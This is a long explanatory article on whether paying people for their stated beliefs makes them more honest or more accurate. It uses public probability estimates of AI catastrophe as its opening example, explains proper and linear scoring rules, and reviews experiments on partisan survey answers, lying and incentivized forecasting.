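# Do monetary stakes make stated beliefs more honest or more accurate? Evidence from experiments, prediction markets and bets on AI catastrophe

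## What does it mean to pay for a belief?

Belief elicitation means finding out how likely a person thinks some event is. Pollsters and journalists usually just ask. Economists who run experiments often add stakes, meaning that the person gains or loses money depending on whether the stated belief proves right. Gamblers and traders take on stakes voluntarily, and people who argue about the future in public sometimes challenge each other to bet. The hope is that stakes will make people say what they really think, or think harder before answering. Stakes could have either effect without the other.

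Some of the most widely discussed probabilities of recent years are stated probabilities, which are numbers people give for how likely an event is, with no payment depending on them. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned over the possibility that AI could cause human extinction. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention in the days that followed. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), backed Coxon and wrote of the chance that AI kills all humans, "I personally think it is greater than 10 percent within the next decade" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Others had given similar numbers before. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%, and Anthropic's chief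 executive, Dario Amodei, has given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

If money depended on the number, the parties would have to agree before anyone paid on what counts as the event, and "really, really badly" would be too vague. Any other changes would depend on what people think is wrong with the number when no money depends on it, and Hubinger's critics did not all see the same problem.

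### Honesty and accuracy

Some people took the post for what Axios describes as "fear marketing", because it came a few weeks before a share offering that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. A report is honest if it matches what the person believes, and these people suspected that Hubinger's did not.

Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, complained instead about accuracy, meaning whether a report matches the facts or the true chance. Gold points out that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no established field has a track record of predicting one, so a figure like 10% comes from prior opinion and judgment, with no data or model behind it. Gold calls such figures subjective credences, which more or less grants that the speaker holds them.

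A stated belief can be honest without being accurate, or the reverse. A forecaster who believes and reports 10% when the true chance is 1% is honest but wrong. One who believes 1% but says 10% to get noticed is dishonest but accurate if the true chance happens to be 10%. Most of the theory of paying for beliefs deals only with honesty. In *A Penny for Your Thoughts*, a survey of the methods economists use, Schlag, Tremewan and van der Weele (2014) say that "truth plays no role" in their framework. The experimenter wants to know what the subject believes, even if the subject is badly mistaken. A payment method can therefore work as designed even when the belief it elicits is wrong.

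Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether it is true or false. Hubinger's post was cheap talk, or close to it, though it could still be sincere. A financial interest counts as a stake here only if it pays according to whether the belief was right. An employee's shares may instead rise or fall with what listeners come to believe about the company. Coxon's resignation doesn't meet the condition either. It came two months before any equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), but the loss is the same whatever AI goes on to do.

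### Four ways money could help

The simplest argument for stakes is that they discourage people from misreporting their beliefs. Someone who overstates a risk for attention, or understates it to please an employer, gives up money by doing so. How well this works depends on how large the stake is relative to what the person would gain by misreporting. A payment of $20 may be enough to stop a student in a laboratory from answering at random, but it would hardly influence anyone whose fortune depends on a $2 trillion share offering.

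Stakes can also make people try harder. A person stopped in the street gives a round number, but may look something up or do the arithmetic if paid for a close answer. Schlag and colleagues explain that economists use bets because a well-designed one gives subjects a reason both to take the task seriously and to report truthfully. But effort helps only where there is something to find out. If Gold is right that no relevant data exist, paying Hubinger to think harder about extinction would not produce any, though it might expose a mistake in the reasoning.

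When betting is voluntary, money affects who states a belief. People who know they are poorly informed can decline to bet, while well-informed people see a chance to profit. The average stated belief may then become more accurate without anyone changing their mind. This sorting works only as well as people judge their own knowledge, and some people will bet because they are confident without being well informed, or because they enjoy gambling.

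Finally, people can stake different amounts. An opinion poll counts every answer once, but in a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens, someone who puts in $10,000 will usually move the price further than someone who puts in $10. This is an advantage if the person staking more is better informed, but a drawback if they just have more money.

Stakes make stated beliefs more honest only by discouraging false reports. Effort, sorting and weighting all affect accuracy, and which of them can operate depends on how a study recruits and pays people. If an experimenter pays every recruit by a formula and counts every answer equally, there is no sorting or weighting. A betting market could therefore beat an unpaid survey even if people answer surveys honestly. A laboratory finding that payment made no difference would also be weak evidence about settings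 where people who know little can choose not to take part.

### From a bet to a number

Nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct, so a product release makes a better example. Suppose someone offers, for $10, a ticket that pays $100 if a certain company releases a new product by the end of June. A person who cares only about average winnings will buy the ticket if they think the chance is above 10% and refuse if they think it is below. Someone who thinks the chance is 12% and someone who thinks it is 90% will both buy, so the purchase shows only that the buyer's estimate is above 10%. Hubinger's statement, "greater than 10 percent", likewise gives a lower bound on his estimate without saying how much higher it is.

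Offering people more options can narrow the range in which their beliefs might lie. In *ExpEcon Methods*, a set of lecture slides on experimental economics, Healy begins with a choice between $100 if an event happens and $100 if it does not. This shows only whether a person thinks the event is more or less than 50% likely. Adding a third option, a sure $75, sorts people into three groups instead of two. Someone who goes by average winnings will bet on the event if they think its probability is above 75%, bet against it if they think it is below 25%, and take the cash in between.

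In *PJ's Elicitation Toolbox*, Healy recommends using a price list to elicit the probability of a single event. On each row, the person chooses between $10 if the event happens and $10 with a known chance, which rises from 0% at the top of the list to 100% at the bottom. Anyone who thinks the event is possible prefers to bet on it at the top and switches to the known chance somewhere further down. The experimenter then picks one row at random and pays according to the choice made there, so anyone who switches at the wrong place risks getting the option they like less. A list with a row for every percentage point locates the belief to within about a point. In practice, the person can type in their probability and let a computer fill in the rows.

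A scoring rule reaches the number in one step. The person reports a probability, *q*, and receives an amount that depends on *q* and on what happens. The rule is proper if a person who maximises expected payment does best by reporting their true belief, *p*. The best known example is the quadratic rule, which grew out of a score that Glenn Brier published in 1950 for checking weather forecasts. With a top payment of $1, it pays

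- 1 − (1 − *q*)² if the event happens,
- 1 − *q*² if it does not.

In both cases the person loses the square of the distance between the report and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 or 0. Someone who believes the chance is *p* expects to earn, on average,

*p*[1 − (1 − *q*)²] + (1 − *p*)[1 − *q*²],

and multiplying out and collecting terms turns this into

1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*q* − *p*)².

The person chooses *q*, and *q* appears only in the last term. That term subtracts something from the total unless *q* equals *p*, when it vanishes. So the honest report is the best one, and the only best one. (Healy reaches the same place by calculus: the slope of expected pay is 2*p*(1 − *q*) − 2(1 − *p*)*q*, which is zero only at *q* = *p*.)

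It is tempting to think that a more common-sense formula would do as well. Why not simply pay people the probability they placed on whatever happened: *q* if the event occurs, and 1 − *q* if it does not? This is the linear rule. For a person who believes the chance is 0.7, the two rules work out like this, in dollars:

| Report | Quadratic, event happens | Quadratic, event does not | Quadratic, average | Linear, average |
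|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Under the quadratic rule, raising the report from 0.7 to 0.9 gains 8 cents if the event happens and loses 32 cents if it does not, so a person whose belief is 0.7 would lose money on average. Under the linear rule, the same change gains or loses 20 cents. The gain is more likely, so the person does best by raising the report all the way to 1.0. For a belief *p* and a report *q*, the linear rule pays (1 − *p*) + (2*p* − 1)*q* on average, which rises with *q* when *p* is above one half and falls with *q* when *p* is below it.

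The linear rule rewards people for understating small probabilities. Someone who sincerely believes that an event has a 12% chance earns about 79 cents on average by reporting 12%, and 88 cents by reporting zero. A person trying to maximise earnings would therefore report zero, and an observer who knew that money was at stake, but did not know the formula, might consider that answer especially trustworthy. The report shows only which side of 50% the person's belief is on, which a single even-money bet would have shown more simply.

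A graph with the person's belief along the bottom and expected pay up the side shows why the quadratic rule succeeds and the linear rule fails. Each possible report is a straight line, running from what it pays if the event doesn't happen to what it pays if it does, so choosing a report means choosing a bet from a menu. Under the quadratic rule, the lines are tangents to a bowl-shaped curve, 1 − *p* + *p*², and each line is the highest only at the belief it names. Under the linear rule, all the lines cross at 50%, and at any other belief the highest line is one of the two extreme reports. Healy states the general theorem, due to Leonard Savage and Mark Schervish, that a rule is proper exactly when its lines are the tangents of a convex curve. There are infinitely many such curves, so there are infinitely many proper rules.

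A proper rule makes the honest report the best one, but other reports may be only slightly worse. Under the quadratic rule, the average loss is the square of the misreport, so being 5 percentage points off costs a quarter of a cent on the dollar. Healy shows that any other proper rule with the same range of payments gives a weaker incentive at some belief, so no other formula does better in the worst case. The derivation also assumes that people care only about average pay. Someone who dislikes risk will shade the report towards 50%. The binarized scoring rule is meant to remove this problem by having the report change the chance of winning a fixed prize instead of the amount paid. Someone who already stands to lose from the event may also misreport, using the payment as insurance.

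### Is a belief just a willingness to bet?

The idea behind all these devices predates the experiments. In the 1920s the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey treated a degree of belief as a disposition to act, measurable by the odds at which a person would bet. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti later treated a probability as a price. In the "promissory note" method that Schlag and colleagues trace to de Finetti, a person states the sum of cash they would value as much as a note that pays, say, $1 if the event occurs. The experimenter then draws an amount at random and gives the person the note if that amount is below the stated sum, or the amount in cash if it is above. Someone who states a false price will sometimes end up with the less valuable of the two. Bradley, in *Ramsey’s Representation Theorem*, argues that Ramsey's formal result is best understood as a solution to the problem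 of measuring partial belief. Ramsey's own view changed, however, and his 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief* replaces the earlier psychological reading of subjective probability with a condition of consistency on people who act to maximise expected utility.

The standard objection is that a bet is evidence of a belief, not the belief itself. Two people can agree completely about the chance of rain, yet one accepts a bet on it and the other refuses because he is short of money or has a religious objection to gambling. In Healy's menu, a cautious person takes the sure $75 over a wider range of beliefs than a risk-neutral person does, so an observer who sees only the choice cannot infer the belief without knowing something about the person's attitude to risk. Ramsey suggested keeping the stakes small so that attitudes to risk would matter less, but Schlag and colleagues note that small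 stakes may also remove much of the reason for paying in the first place.

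## Do people misreport their beliefs when answers are free?

Most of the evidence comes from surveys of American Democrats and Republicans, who tend to give answers that flatter their own side. In 1988 interviewers asked whether unemployment had got better or worse since 1980. It had fallen from 7.1% to 5.5% under Ronald Reagan, but only about 30% of strong Democrats said it had improved, compared with over 80% of strong Republicans. Under Bill Clinton, Republicans were slower to notice that the budget deficit had shrunk (Prior, Sood and Khanna, 2015, *You Cannot be Serious*).

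Democrats who said in 1988 that unemployment had not improved under Reagan may have believed it. Or they may have known it had improved but not wanted to give him credit, since a false answer carried no penalty. Political scientists use the term "expressive responding" for survey answers that are more partisan than the respondent's own view of the facts.

### Paying for correct answers

Prior and colleagues asked nationally representative samples five questions about the economy, on topics such as the unemployment rate and the federal debt, in 2004 and 2008. A time limit made it harder to look up the answers. Some respondents, chosen at random, earned $1 for each correct answer in 2004 and $2 in 2008. George W. Bush was president both times, so Republicans had a motive to understate economic problems and Democrats to overstate them. Prior and colleagues measured bias as the percentage of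 answers that erred in favour of the respondent's own party, minus the percentage that erred the other way. Across the two surveys, this bias was 11.5 points without payment and 6.1 with it.

The 2008 survey also had a group who got no money but read a message saying it was "really important" to answer as accurately as they could. The results, as percentages of all answers, were:

| | No incentive | $2 per correct answer | Appeal only |
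|---|---|---|---|
| Error flattering own party | 38.3 | 34.1 | 34.9 |
| Correct | 33.2 | 35.7 | 33.5 |
| Error flattering the other party | 28.4 | 30.3 | 31.6 |
| Bias (first row minus third) | 9.9 | 3.8 | 3.4 |

The appeal reduced bias about as much as the money did, but people who read it were hardly more likely to answer correctly. They made fewer errors that favoured their own party and more that favoured the other. These estimates are rough because each group had only 200 to 250 partisans, but it seems that people can drop a partisan slant without knowing the answer any better.

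Without incentives, the respondents who knew most about politics were the most biased. Money and the appeal both removed that pattern, while people who knew little answered much as before. One would expect this if some of the bias was concealment, because people can only hide an awkward fact if they know it.

*Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (Bullock, Gerber and colleagues, 2015) found a similar effect. Its first experiment was part of a large internet survey in 2008. The paid group entered a raffle for an Amazon gift card, and each correct answer improved their chances. Payment shrank the gap between the parties' answers by slightly more than half.

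### Why pay for "don't know"?

Paying only for correct answers does little to discourage partisan guesses. Suppose a question has four possible answers and a correct one earns $1. Someone with no idea which is right expects to earn 25 cents whichever they choose, so they lose nothing by choosing the one that makes their party look good. If "don't know" earns a guaranteed 30 cents, the partisan guess costs them 5 cents on average. Someone who is 60% sure of an answer still earns more on average by giving it.

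In their second experiment, run in 2012 on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, Bullock and colleagues also paid some people for answering "don't know". Paying only for correct answers reduced the gap between the parties by about 60%, and paying for both reduced it by about 80%. Many of the partisan answers that people still gave when paid only for correct ones were evidently guesses, made by people who knew they were guessing. These people were not exactly lying, since they had no contrary belief to hide. But a pollster who counts their answers as beliefs will find far more disagreement about facts than there is.

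### Insincere or careless?

Commentators disagreed about what the payments revealed. Marginal Revolution's *Partisan Bias Diminishes When Partisans Pay* (2013) took an early version of the Bullock paper as evidence that respondents "don't actually believe what they say". The economist Bryan Caplan, in Bet On It's *The Myth of the Rational Voter*, welcomed the same result as support for a different view, that people are irrational about politics because their mistakes do them so little harm. On his account, people may believe their partisan answers until someone gives them a reason to think.

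A Republican who is asked about unemployment under a Democratic president and doesn't know the figure might think the president is doing a bad job, infer that unemployment must be high, and say so. That answer is biased but sincere. Offered $2, the same person may remember that a sister found work quickly after being laid off, and give a lower number. The payment has changed the belief, but an experimenter who sees only the two answers could easily conclude that the first was insincere. *Partisan Bias in Surveys* (Bullock and Lenz 2019), a review that Bullock co-wrote four years after the experiments, concludes that partisan gaps often do not come from sincere, considered differences of belief, but that it is hard to tell what does cause them.

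Payment can also make answers less honest. A respondent who thinks the official statistics are rigged, and who expects the researcher to trust them, earns the money by giving the official figure rather than their own estimate. For a question like unemployment, the researcher can ask explicitly for the official rate, but that doesn't work when the dispute is about whether the official account is true. Partly for such reasons, Malka and Adelman (2022), in *Expressive Survey Responding*, consider the evidence for insincere answers limited. They also dispute the idea that insincere partisans will act on what they privately know, since someone who says out of loyalty that an election was stolen may also act out of loyalty.

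### Betting on a stolen election

Paying people for the "correct" answer would not work for Donald Trump's claim that fraud cost him the 2020 election, because some respondents would disagree with researchers about what that answer is. In *Expressive Responding and Trump's Big Lie*, Graham and Yair (2022) instead let people bet on predictions consistent with the claim. These concerned who would be president on a given date, which respondents and researchers could agree on afterwards.

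In the first study, at the end of November 2020, about 930 Republicans predicted who would be president on 21 January, and 26.6% said Trump. They then each chose a ticket for a $100 prize draw, valid only if the person named on it was president that day. Only 20.9% chose Trump, so about a fifth of those who had predicted Trump seem not to have meant it. The second study took place in July 2021, when there was a rumour that new evidence of fraud would return Trump to office by the end of August. Of the Republicans who simply answered a question, 14.9% expected this. In a separate, randomly chosen group who picked tickets for a $500 draw, the figure was 14.5%.

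Graham and Yair conclude that large majorities of the people who made these predictions were sincere. But if each draw had one winner, a ticket was worth at most about 10 cents in both studies, because the study with the larger prize had nearly five times as many entrants. Some people will give up that much to annoy a pollster. In the second study, 7.6% of Democrats also predicted Trump's return, and 8.3% did so when there was a prize. Hardly any Democrats can have believed it, so some of these answers were probably careless clicks, and presumably some of the Republican ones were too.

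The bets also leave out most of the people who endorsed the fraud claim. In the July 2021 survey, 55.0% of Republicans who were asked directly agreed that Joe Biden won only because of voter fraud, several times the share who expected Trump back by August. Graham and Yair checked the answers of that larger group with a list experiment. Each person saw a list of statements and said only how many they agreed with, and only some lists included the fraud claim. The difference in the average count between the two sets of lists estimates the share who agree with the claim, without revealing any individual's answer. That estimate was 52.7%, close to the direct answer, though the margin of error was wide enough that the true gap could be several points. In another survey, asking people to be honest also made no difference.

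About half of the respondents who endorsed the claim were confident in it, and the rest thought it was probably true. The published version of the paper, *Expressive Responding and Belief in 2020 Election Fraud* (2024), reaches the same conclusions. Graham treats the case as an exception, and a separate brief, *Trump's Big Lie*, describes it in its subtitle as a rare confirmed example of widespread belief in misinformation. According to the brief, polls exaggerate such belief on most issues because respondents guess or misreport their beliefs.

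### How much of the gap is misreporting?

Graham (2026), in *Partisan Expressive Responding*, reanalysed data from 44 American studies in 25 articles and preprints. On average, researchers' measures to discourage partisan answers reduced partisan bias by about a quarter, with the typical difference between the parties falling from about 19% of the response scale to 14%. Paying for correct answers reduced bias by about a third. Honesty requests had a small effect, and Graham detected no effect from list experiments. Results varied a good deal, and in Fahey's (2022) experiment on election fraud, reported in *The Big Lie*, one of the treatments significantly increased bias.

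The share of the partisan gap that comes from lying could be more or less than a quarter. It could be more because a small payment or a polite request may not stop everyone who is misreporting, and less because payment also makes people think harder and sometimes look things up. If people misreported out of party loyalty, the strongest partisans would probably do it most, but Graham found no clear sign that they do. There is also no convincing evidence that larger payments work better than small ones.

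Some people do lie, however. Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks showed respondents photographs of the crowds at Barack Obama's and Trump's inaugurations and asked which photograph showed more people. About 15% of Republicans picked Trump's, where the crowd was plainly smaller, compared with 4% of Democrats. Ignorance and lazy reasoning are unlikely to explain that difference, because respondents could see both pictures as they answered.

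In *When Talk Isn't Cheap*, Rholes and Wabitsch (2026) surveyed people about inflation before and after the 2024 presidential election, in September 2024 and again in March 2025. When pay did not depend on accuracy, Democrats' average forecast for the coming year rose from 1.72% to 11.62% between the two surveys, while Republicans' fell from 6.02% to −2.12%. Among people who could earn up to $10, paid a year later, if their forecast proved close, the gap between the parties was about 70% smaller. Rholes and Wabitsch attribute most partisan disagreement about inflation to cheap talk.

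Graham ran the other experiment in April and May 2025, recruiting over 2,800 people to predict growth, unemployment and inflation figures that the government had not yet released. *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* (Dolan, 2025) reports that a $2 bonus for a correct prediction hardly changed the gap between Republicans and Democrats, although people who could earn it spent longer on the questions and looked up more information. Republicans were more positive than Democrats by 0.44 standard deviations without the bonus and by 0.38 with it, a change that could easily be due to chance.

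The studies differed in both their payments and their questions. An open question about inflation lets people write down extreme numbers, and an average forecast of 11.62% may reflect protest or confusion as much as a considered view. Paying for accuracy gives people a reason to drop such numbers whether or not they believed them. Rholes and Wabitsch also found that payment reduced disagreement within each party, as more careful answering would. Their 70% is therefore better read as the share of the gap that disappears when people are paid for accuracy than as the share that was dishonest.

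These studies show that some partisans misreport when answers are free, but most of the measured difference between the parties usually remains after attempts to stop them. More honest answers also need not be more accurate. In *Less Partisan but No More Competent*, Graham and Yair asked Americans and Israelis to sort political statements into facts and opinions. Some participants could first say whether they agreed with each statement, which gave them another way to express party feeling. Answers that expressed party feeling had inflated the gap between political opponents by about 50–60% in the United States and 30% in Israel. Removing them did not make the sorting significantly more accurate, because some people had been getting the right answer out of party loyalty.

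### Many people avoid lying even when it pays

In Healy's slides on incentives, the first argument against paying for beliefs is that people don't like to lie. One experiment Healy cites is Uri Gneezy's *Deception* (2005). One player knew how two options would divide some money, and told a second player, who did not know, which option would earn the second player more. The second player then chose. When a lie could gain the first player $1 and cost the second player $1, 36% lied. When it could cost the second player $10 instead, 17% lied, and when both amounts were $10, 52% did. In a comparison group, people could take the extra $10 at the other player's expense without lying, and 90% did so, which suggests that many people were unwilling to lie for money they would otherwise have taken.

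In *Lies in Disguise* (2013), Urs Fischbacher and Franziska Föllmi-Heusi removed any risk of getting caught lying by having subjects roll a die in private and report the number. A report of one to five paid that many Swiss francs, and a six paid nothing. If everyone had been honest, about 17% would have reported a six, but only about 6% did. The ratio of the second figure to the first implies that an estimated 39% would tell the truth even when it earned them nothing. About 20% lied to get the maximum payment. Others lied for less, often reporting a four instead of a five.

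Partisans who give a false answer in an anonymous survey earn no money, only the satisfaction of backing their side. That makes it less surprising that most of the partisan gap remains when respondents are paid for correct answers. But a die shows one number, so anyone who reports another knows they are lying, while a belief about the economy or a distant risk may be vague enough to allow several answers that don't feel like lies.

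### When free answers mislead

People are more likely to give misleading unpaid answers when they want to please someone, persuade them or show loyalty, and being wrong would do them little personal harm. *The Expressive Value of Answering Survey Questions* finds that people get the most satisfaction from expressing themselves on matters that connect easily to party politics, and that they do it more for themselves than to be heard. Others may be responding to social pressure. The political scientist Elizabeth Connors, in a passage reproduced by Election Law Blog, reports that people who genuinely believe the 2020 election was stolen press fellow party members to say so too. Misreporting seems less likely on topics closer to people's own lives. *Economic Evaluations and Partisan Faultfinding*, which uses daily Gallup polls, finds that party feeling affects answers about the state of society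 more than answers about the respondent's own finances.

None of these experiments concerned AI, so we can only infer what they imply for public statements about AI risk. Campaigners who want strict regulation have a reason to give a high probability of catastrophe, and investors who fear regulation have a reason to give a low one. Employees of AI companies could be pulled either way, since talk of danger may advertise how powerful the product is but may also frighten customers and legislators. Loyalty matters too, since a researcher may be embarrassed to say 0.1% if their friends all worry about extinction, or 10% if their colleagues find the subject ridiculous.

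The personal consequences of stating a belief are harder to judge. Giving an estimate has no direct consequences, but people who speak under their own names can lose friends, credibility or a job, which an anonymous survey respondent cannot. An employee who warns that the company's product could kill everyone probably risks more at work than one who plays the danger down, so the warning is less likely to be an attempt to please the employer. Among activists, sceptics may risk more by speaking up.

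If the dislike of lying that people show in experiments extends to statements about AI risk, they probably shade their estimates more often than they lie outright. Someone who finds any probability of AI catastrophe from 2% to 20% reasonable can tell a journalist "more than 10%" and an investor "a few percent" without feeling dishonest either time.

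## Do payments make people's answers more accurate?

To test whether payment makes answers more accurate, and not just more honest, researchers need something to check the answers against. They can use a published figure, a later outcome, or an event whose probability everyone knows, such as a described roll of a die. When the experimenter has told the subject the probability, economists call the subject's belief about it an induced belief. Experiments of these kinds have offered people from a few cents to more than a month's income for being right.

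### Small payments that helped

In a public goods game, each member of a group decides how much money to keep and how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenter enlarges and divides equally. The group earns most if everyone contributes, but each player earns more by holding back. Gächter and Renner (2010), in *The effects of (incentivized) belief elicitation in public goods experiments*, had people play this game several times and state their beliefs about the others' contributions. The beliefs were significantly more accurate when accuracy earned money. But players who could earn money for accurate guesses also tended to contribute more than players who guessed without pay or did not guess at all, so the payment affected the behaviour people were trying to predict.

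A survey about American inflation produced a more striking change. For *Incentivizing Inflation Expectations*, Drobot, Puzzello and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,000 US residents in September 2024 through Prolific, a website that finds participants for research. Everyone got $2 at once. A year later, a quarter of them would get another $4 whatever they answered, while the rest could earn up to $10, depending on how accurate one of their forecasts proved. They set the amounts so that people in every group could expect to earn about the same, whether or not their pay depended on accuracy.

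The first forecast was a single best guess of inflation over the coming year. For half of the sample, this guess could earn money. A perfect guess was worth $10, and each percentage point of error halved the payment, so a guess that was two points off earned $2.50. (Half of the people in this group knew that the payment might depend on a later question instead.) The results were:

| | No payment for accuracy | Payment for accuracy |
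|---|---|---|
| Average forecast | 6.13% | 2.73% |
| Standard deviation | 23.78 points | 16.98 points |
| Forecasts that were round numbers | 91.4% | 77.2% |

Professional forecasters expected 2.11% on average. Drobot and colleagues compared people's answers with the professionals' because the true figure was still a year away, so they found only that payment brought ordinary people closer to expert opinion. People who could earn money for the first forecast also spent one to two minutes longer on the survey, which took the flat-fee group about nine and a half minutes.

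The average must have improved more than most of the individual forecasts did, because errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average. Even with payment, the forecasts had a standard deviation of nearly 17 points, compared with 0.3 among the professionals, so some people still gave wild answers. Payment seems to have removed many of the forecasts that a moment's thought would have ruled out.

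Payment has had less effect in other economic surveys. According to Drobot and colleagues' review of earlier work, it appears not to affect people's beliefs about recessions and unemployment. A bonus also hardly changed the gap between the economic forecasts of the two parties' supporters in Graham's 2025 experiment.

### Did the payment rule narrow the forecasts?

After making a best guess, everyone in the inflation survey read the Federal Reserve's own forecast and then divided 100% among ten ranges of inflation. When this second answer could earn money, it paid $10 multiplied by the probability placed on the correct range. This is the linear rule, which rewards exaggeration. Suppose someone thinks inflation has a 50% chance of being between 2% and 4%, a 30% chance of being between 4% and 8%, and a 20% chance of being between 0% and 2%. An honest answer would earn them $3.80 on average,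 compared with $5 for putting all 100% on the range from 2% to 4%.

People who could earn money for this answer put more weight on the range that contained the Federal Reserve's forecast. Drobot and colleagues conclude that payment made people learn more from the forecast, about three times as much by one estimate. But someone who learned nothing extra and understood the payment formula would also have moved weight towards the most likely range, so the estimate is weak evidence that payment increased learning.

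The linear rule cannot explain the fall in the average from 6.13% to 2.73%, or the drop in the standard deviation, because those figures come from the best guesses, which earned money under the halving rule. The drawback of the halving rule is that it pays very little for a guess that is several points off, so people do best by naming a figure at or near the one they consider most likely, even if they also see a serious chance of something much higher. If someone believes there is a 60% chance of 3% inflation and a 40% chance of 10%, the average of those possibilities is 5.8%, but a guess of 5.8% would earn about $1.08 on average, and a guess of 3% would earn about $6.03.

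Someone who worries about high inflation might therefore give a lower number when paid, without changing their mind. This could explain some of the fall in the average. It might also explain some of the narrowing, if people disagree more about how bad things could get than about what is most likely. It doesn't explain why people who stood to earn money wrote 2.7% instead of 3% or took longer over the survey, so part of the change probably came from extra care.

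Drobot and colleagues knew that their rule for the ten ranges did not reward strict honesty. They chose simple rules because earlier experiments suggested that people answer better when they understand how they will be paid.

### Small payments that did little or made things worse

In *Online Belief Elicitation Methods*, Burdea and Woon (2021) compared a flat fee with two payment methods that in theory reward honesty. They recruited 470 American workers on Mechanical Turk in December 2019. One group received 20 cents for each part of the task regardless of their answers. The other two could win 40 cents in each part, one under the binarized scoring rule and the other under a version of Healy's price list.

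Average accuracy was the same in all three groups on questions about induced beliefs, such as the chance that a die would show a number no greater than six. Less educated workers were more accurate when accuracy paid, which suggests that some of those on the flat fee had not been trying very hard. Workers also stated their confidence in their answers to a short quiz on politics and history, and those who could win a prize were less likely to say exactly 50%. Burdea and Woon suggest that payment led people to form a view when they might otherwise have left the slider in the middle. That may be an improvement, but an answer further from 50% isn't necessarily more accurate.

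Many of the workers understood too little about probability to give accurate answers. Before telling them about the prizes, Burdea and Woon asked them six simple questions, including how likely a die is to come up even. The average score was 3.1 out of six, and 18% of the workers got none right. The workers then also had to understand the payment method. Those using the price-list method correctly answered only 47% of the questions about how it worked on the first try, compared with 73% for those using the binarized rule.

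*A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online* (Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, 2026) later compared the same methods and found that people made larger errors under the binarized rule than when researchers simply asked them for the probability. The price-list method also reduced accuracy, though by less, and both methods took more time and effort. Accuracy fell, probably because people spent some of that effort on the payment method instead of the question. According to the research blog post *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, people who were good with probabilities avoided some of the errors under the price-list method but did no better than others under the binarized rule.

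Gary Charness, Uri Gneezy and Vlastimil Rasocha had already warned of this in a 2021 review of ways to measure beliefs. According to Drobot and colleagues' summary of the review, simple methods that do not strictly reward honesty may work better than complicated ones that do, especially among people who struggle with numbers or have limited attention.

University students in a laboratory, with an experimenter present to explain the rules, should find complicated payments easier to follow, but even there the case for payment is mixed. Burdea and Woon report that in laboratory studies, beliefs stated under proper scoring rules predict people's later actions better than unpaid beliefs do, but are no closer to the objective truth. If so, payment may help researchers learn which beliefs people are acting on, but do little to help them get accurate answers.

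### Thinking harder or looking it up?

When payment improves an answer, the person may have thought harder or looked it up online. Grewenig, Lergetporer and colleagues (2019), in *Incentives, Search Engines, and the Elicitation of Subjective Beliefs*, tried to separate these two explanations. In 2017 they asked about 3,700 Germans, in a representative online survey, how much people with and without a university degree earn and how much the state spends each year on a pupil in a public school. Some respondents, chosen at random for each topic, could earn a bonus worth about 30 euro cents if their answer was roughly right.

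The bonus made people spend about 20 seconds longer on the earnings question, but their answers were no more accurate. It did improve answers about school spending, where the true figure was €7,400 a year. The share of answers in the range that qualified for the bonus rose from 37% to 50%, though that range was wide, from about €1,300 to €13,500. The share within 10% of the truth rose from 3% to 7%.

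Grewenig and colleagues noticed that the answers of people who could earn the bonus clustered at €6,000, €6,300, €6,500 and €6,700, which were all among the top results when the researchers typed the question into Google. In the paid group, 277 people gave a figure from the search results, compared with 50 in the unpaid group, a difference of about 12 percentage points. A search for average earnings by level of education gave no ready answer, because no official source published those averages and the researchers had to calculate them from census data.

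Payment raised the share of roughly correct answers by 13 points. These extra Google figures would explain about 7 of those points if the people who looked up school spending would otherwise have done only as well as the unpaid group. Some people probably found other figures online, so searching may well explain more than that. But it may not explain the whole effect, because payment also made people less likely to give an absurdly low answer of under €100, which they could have avoided with a little thought.

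The following year, Grewenig and colleagues surveyed a new sample of about 4,000 people without offering a bonus, but told half of them they could search the internet for the answer. This raised the share of roughly correct answers by 9 points and the share within 10% of the truth by 5 points, similar to the effects of the bonus. In another survey, they told some respondents that it was very important to answer as accurately as possible. This did not improve accuracy, much like the appeal in Prior and colleagues' 2008 survey.

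Looking up the answer is fine if the person asking just wants a good estimate, but it's a problem for a political scientist who wants to know what voters believe about school budgets. A figure that a voter has just looked up doesn't show what the voter believed before being asked.

Searching probably mattered much less in the inflation survey. When Drobot and colleagues repeated it with a new group, 15% of people who could earn money for accuracy said they had consulted a source, compared with 8% of the others. The extra 7% could have lowered the average forecast by 3.4 points on their own only if each of them had cut their forecast by almost 50 points. Some people may have searched without admitting it, but it seems more likely that many respondents already knew roughly what inflation was and had not bothered to use that knowledge.

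### More than a month's income for a right answer

A $10 bonus may be too small to make people think hard. Economists have often raised this objection to experiments in which people make mistakes, but testing it with large bonuses is expensive in a rich country. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, therefore ran their experiment in Nairobi, with 1,236 university students whose median income was about $120 a month. Each student answered two questions with no bonus available, then two questions of another type with a bonus. The experimenters picked one of the second pair at random and paid the bonus if the student had answered it correctly. They randomly assigned some students a possible bonus of $1.30, a normal sum for such experiments, and others $130.

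People often get these questions wrong in predictable ways. In one type, students estimate the chance that a woman has breast cancer after a positive mammogram, given that 1% of women screened at her age have it, that the test detects 80% of cases, and that it also comes back positive for 9.6% of women without cancer. Out of 1,000 women, about 10 have cancer and 8 of those test positive, as do about 95 of the 990 who don't have it. The chance is 8 out of 103, or just under 8%. Most people give a far higher answer because they neglect how rare the disease is. Some students saw the problem in percentages, and others saw it as counts of people, with a diagram.

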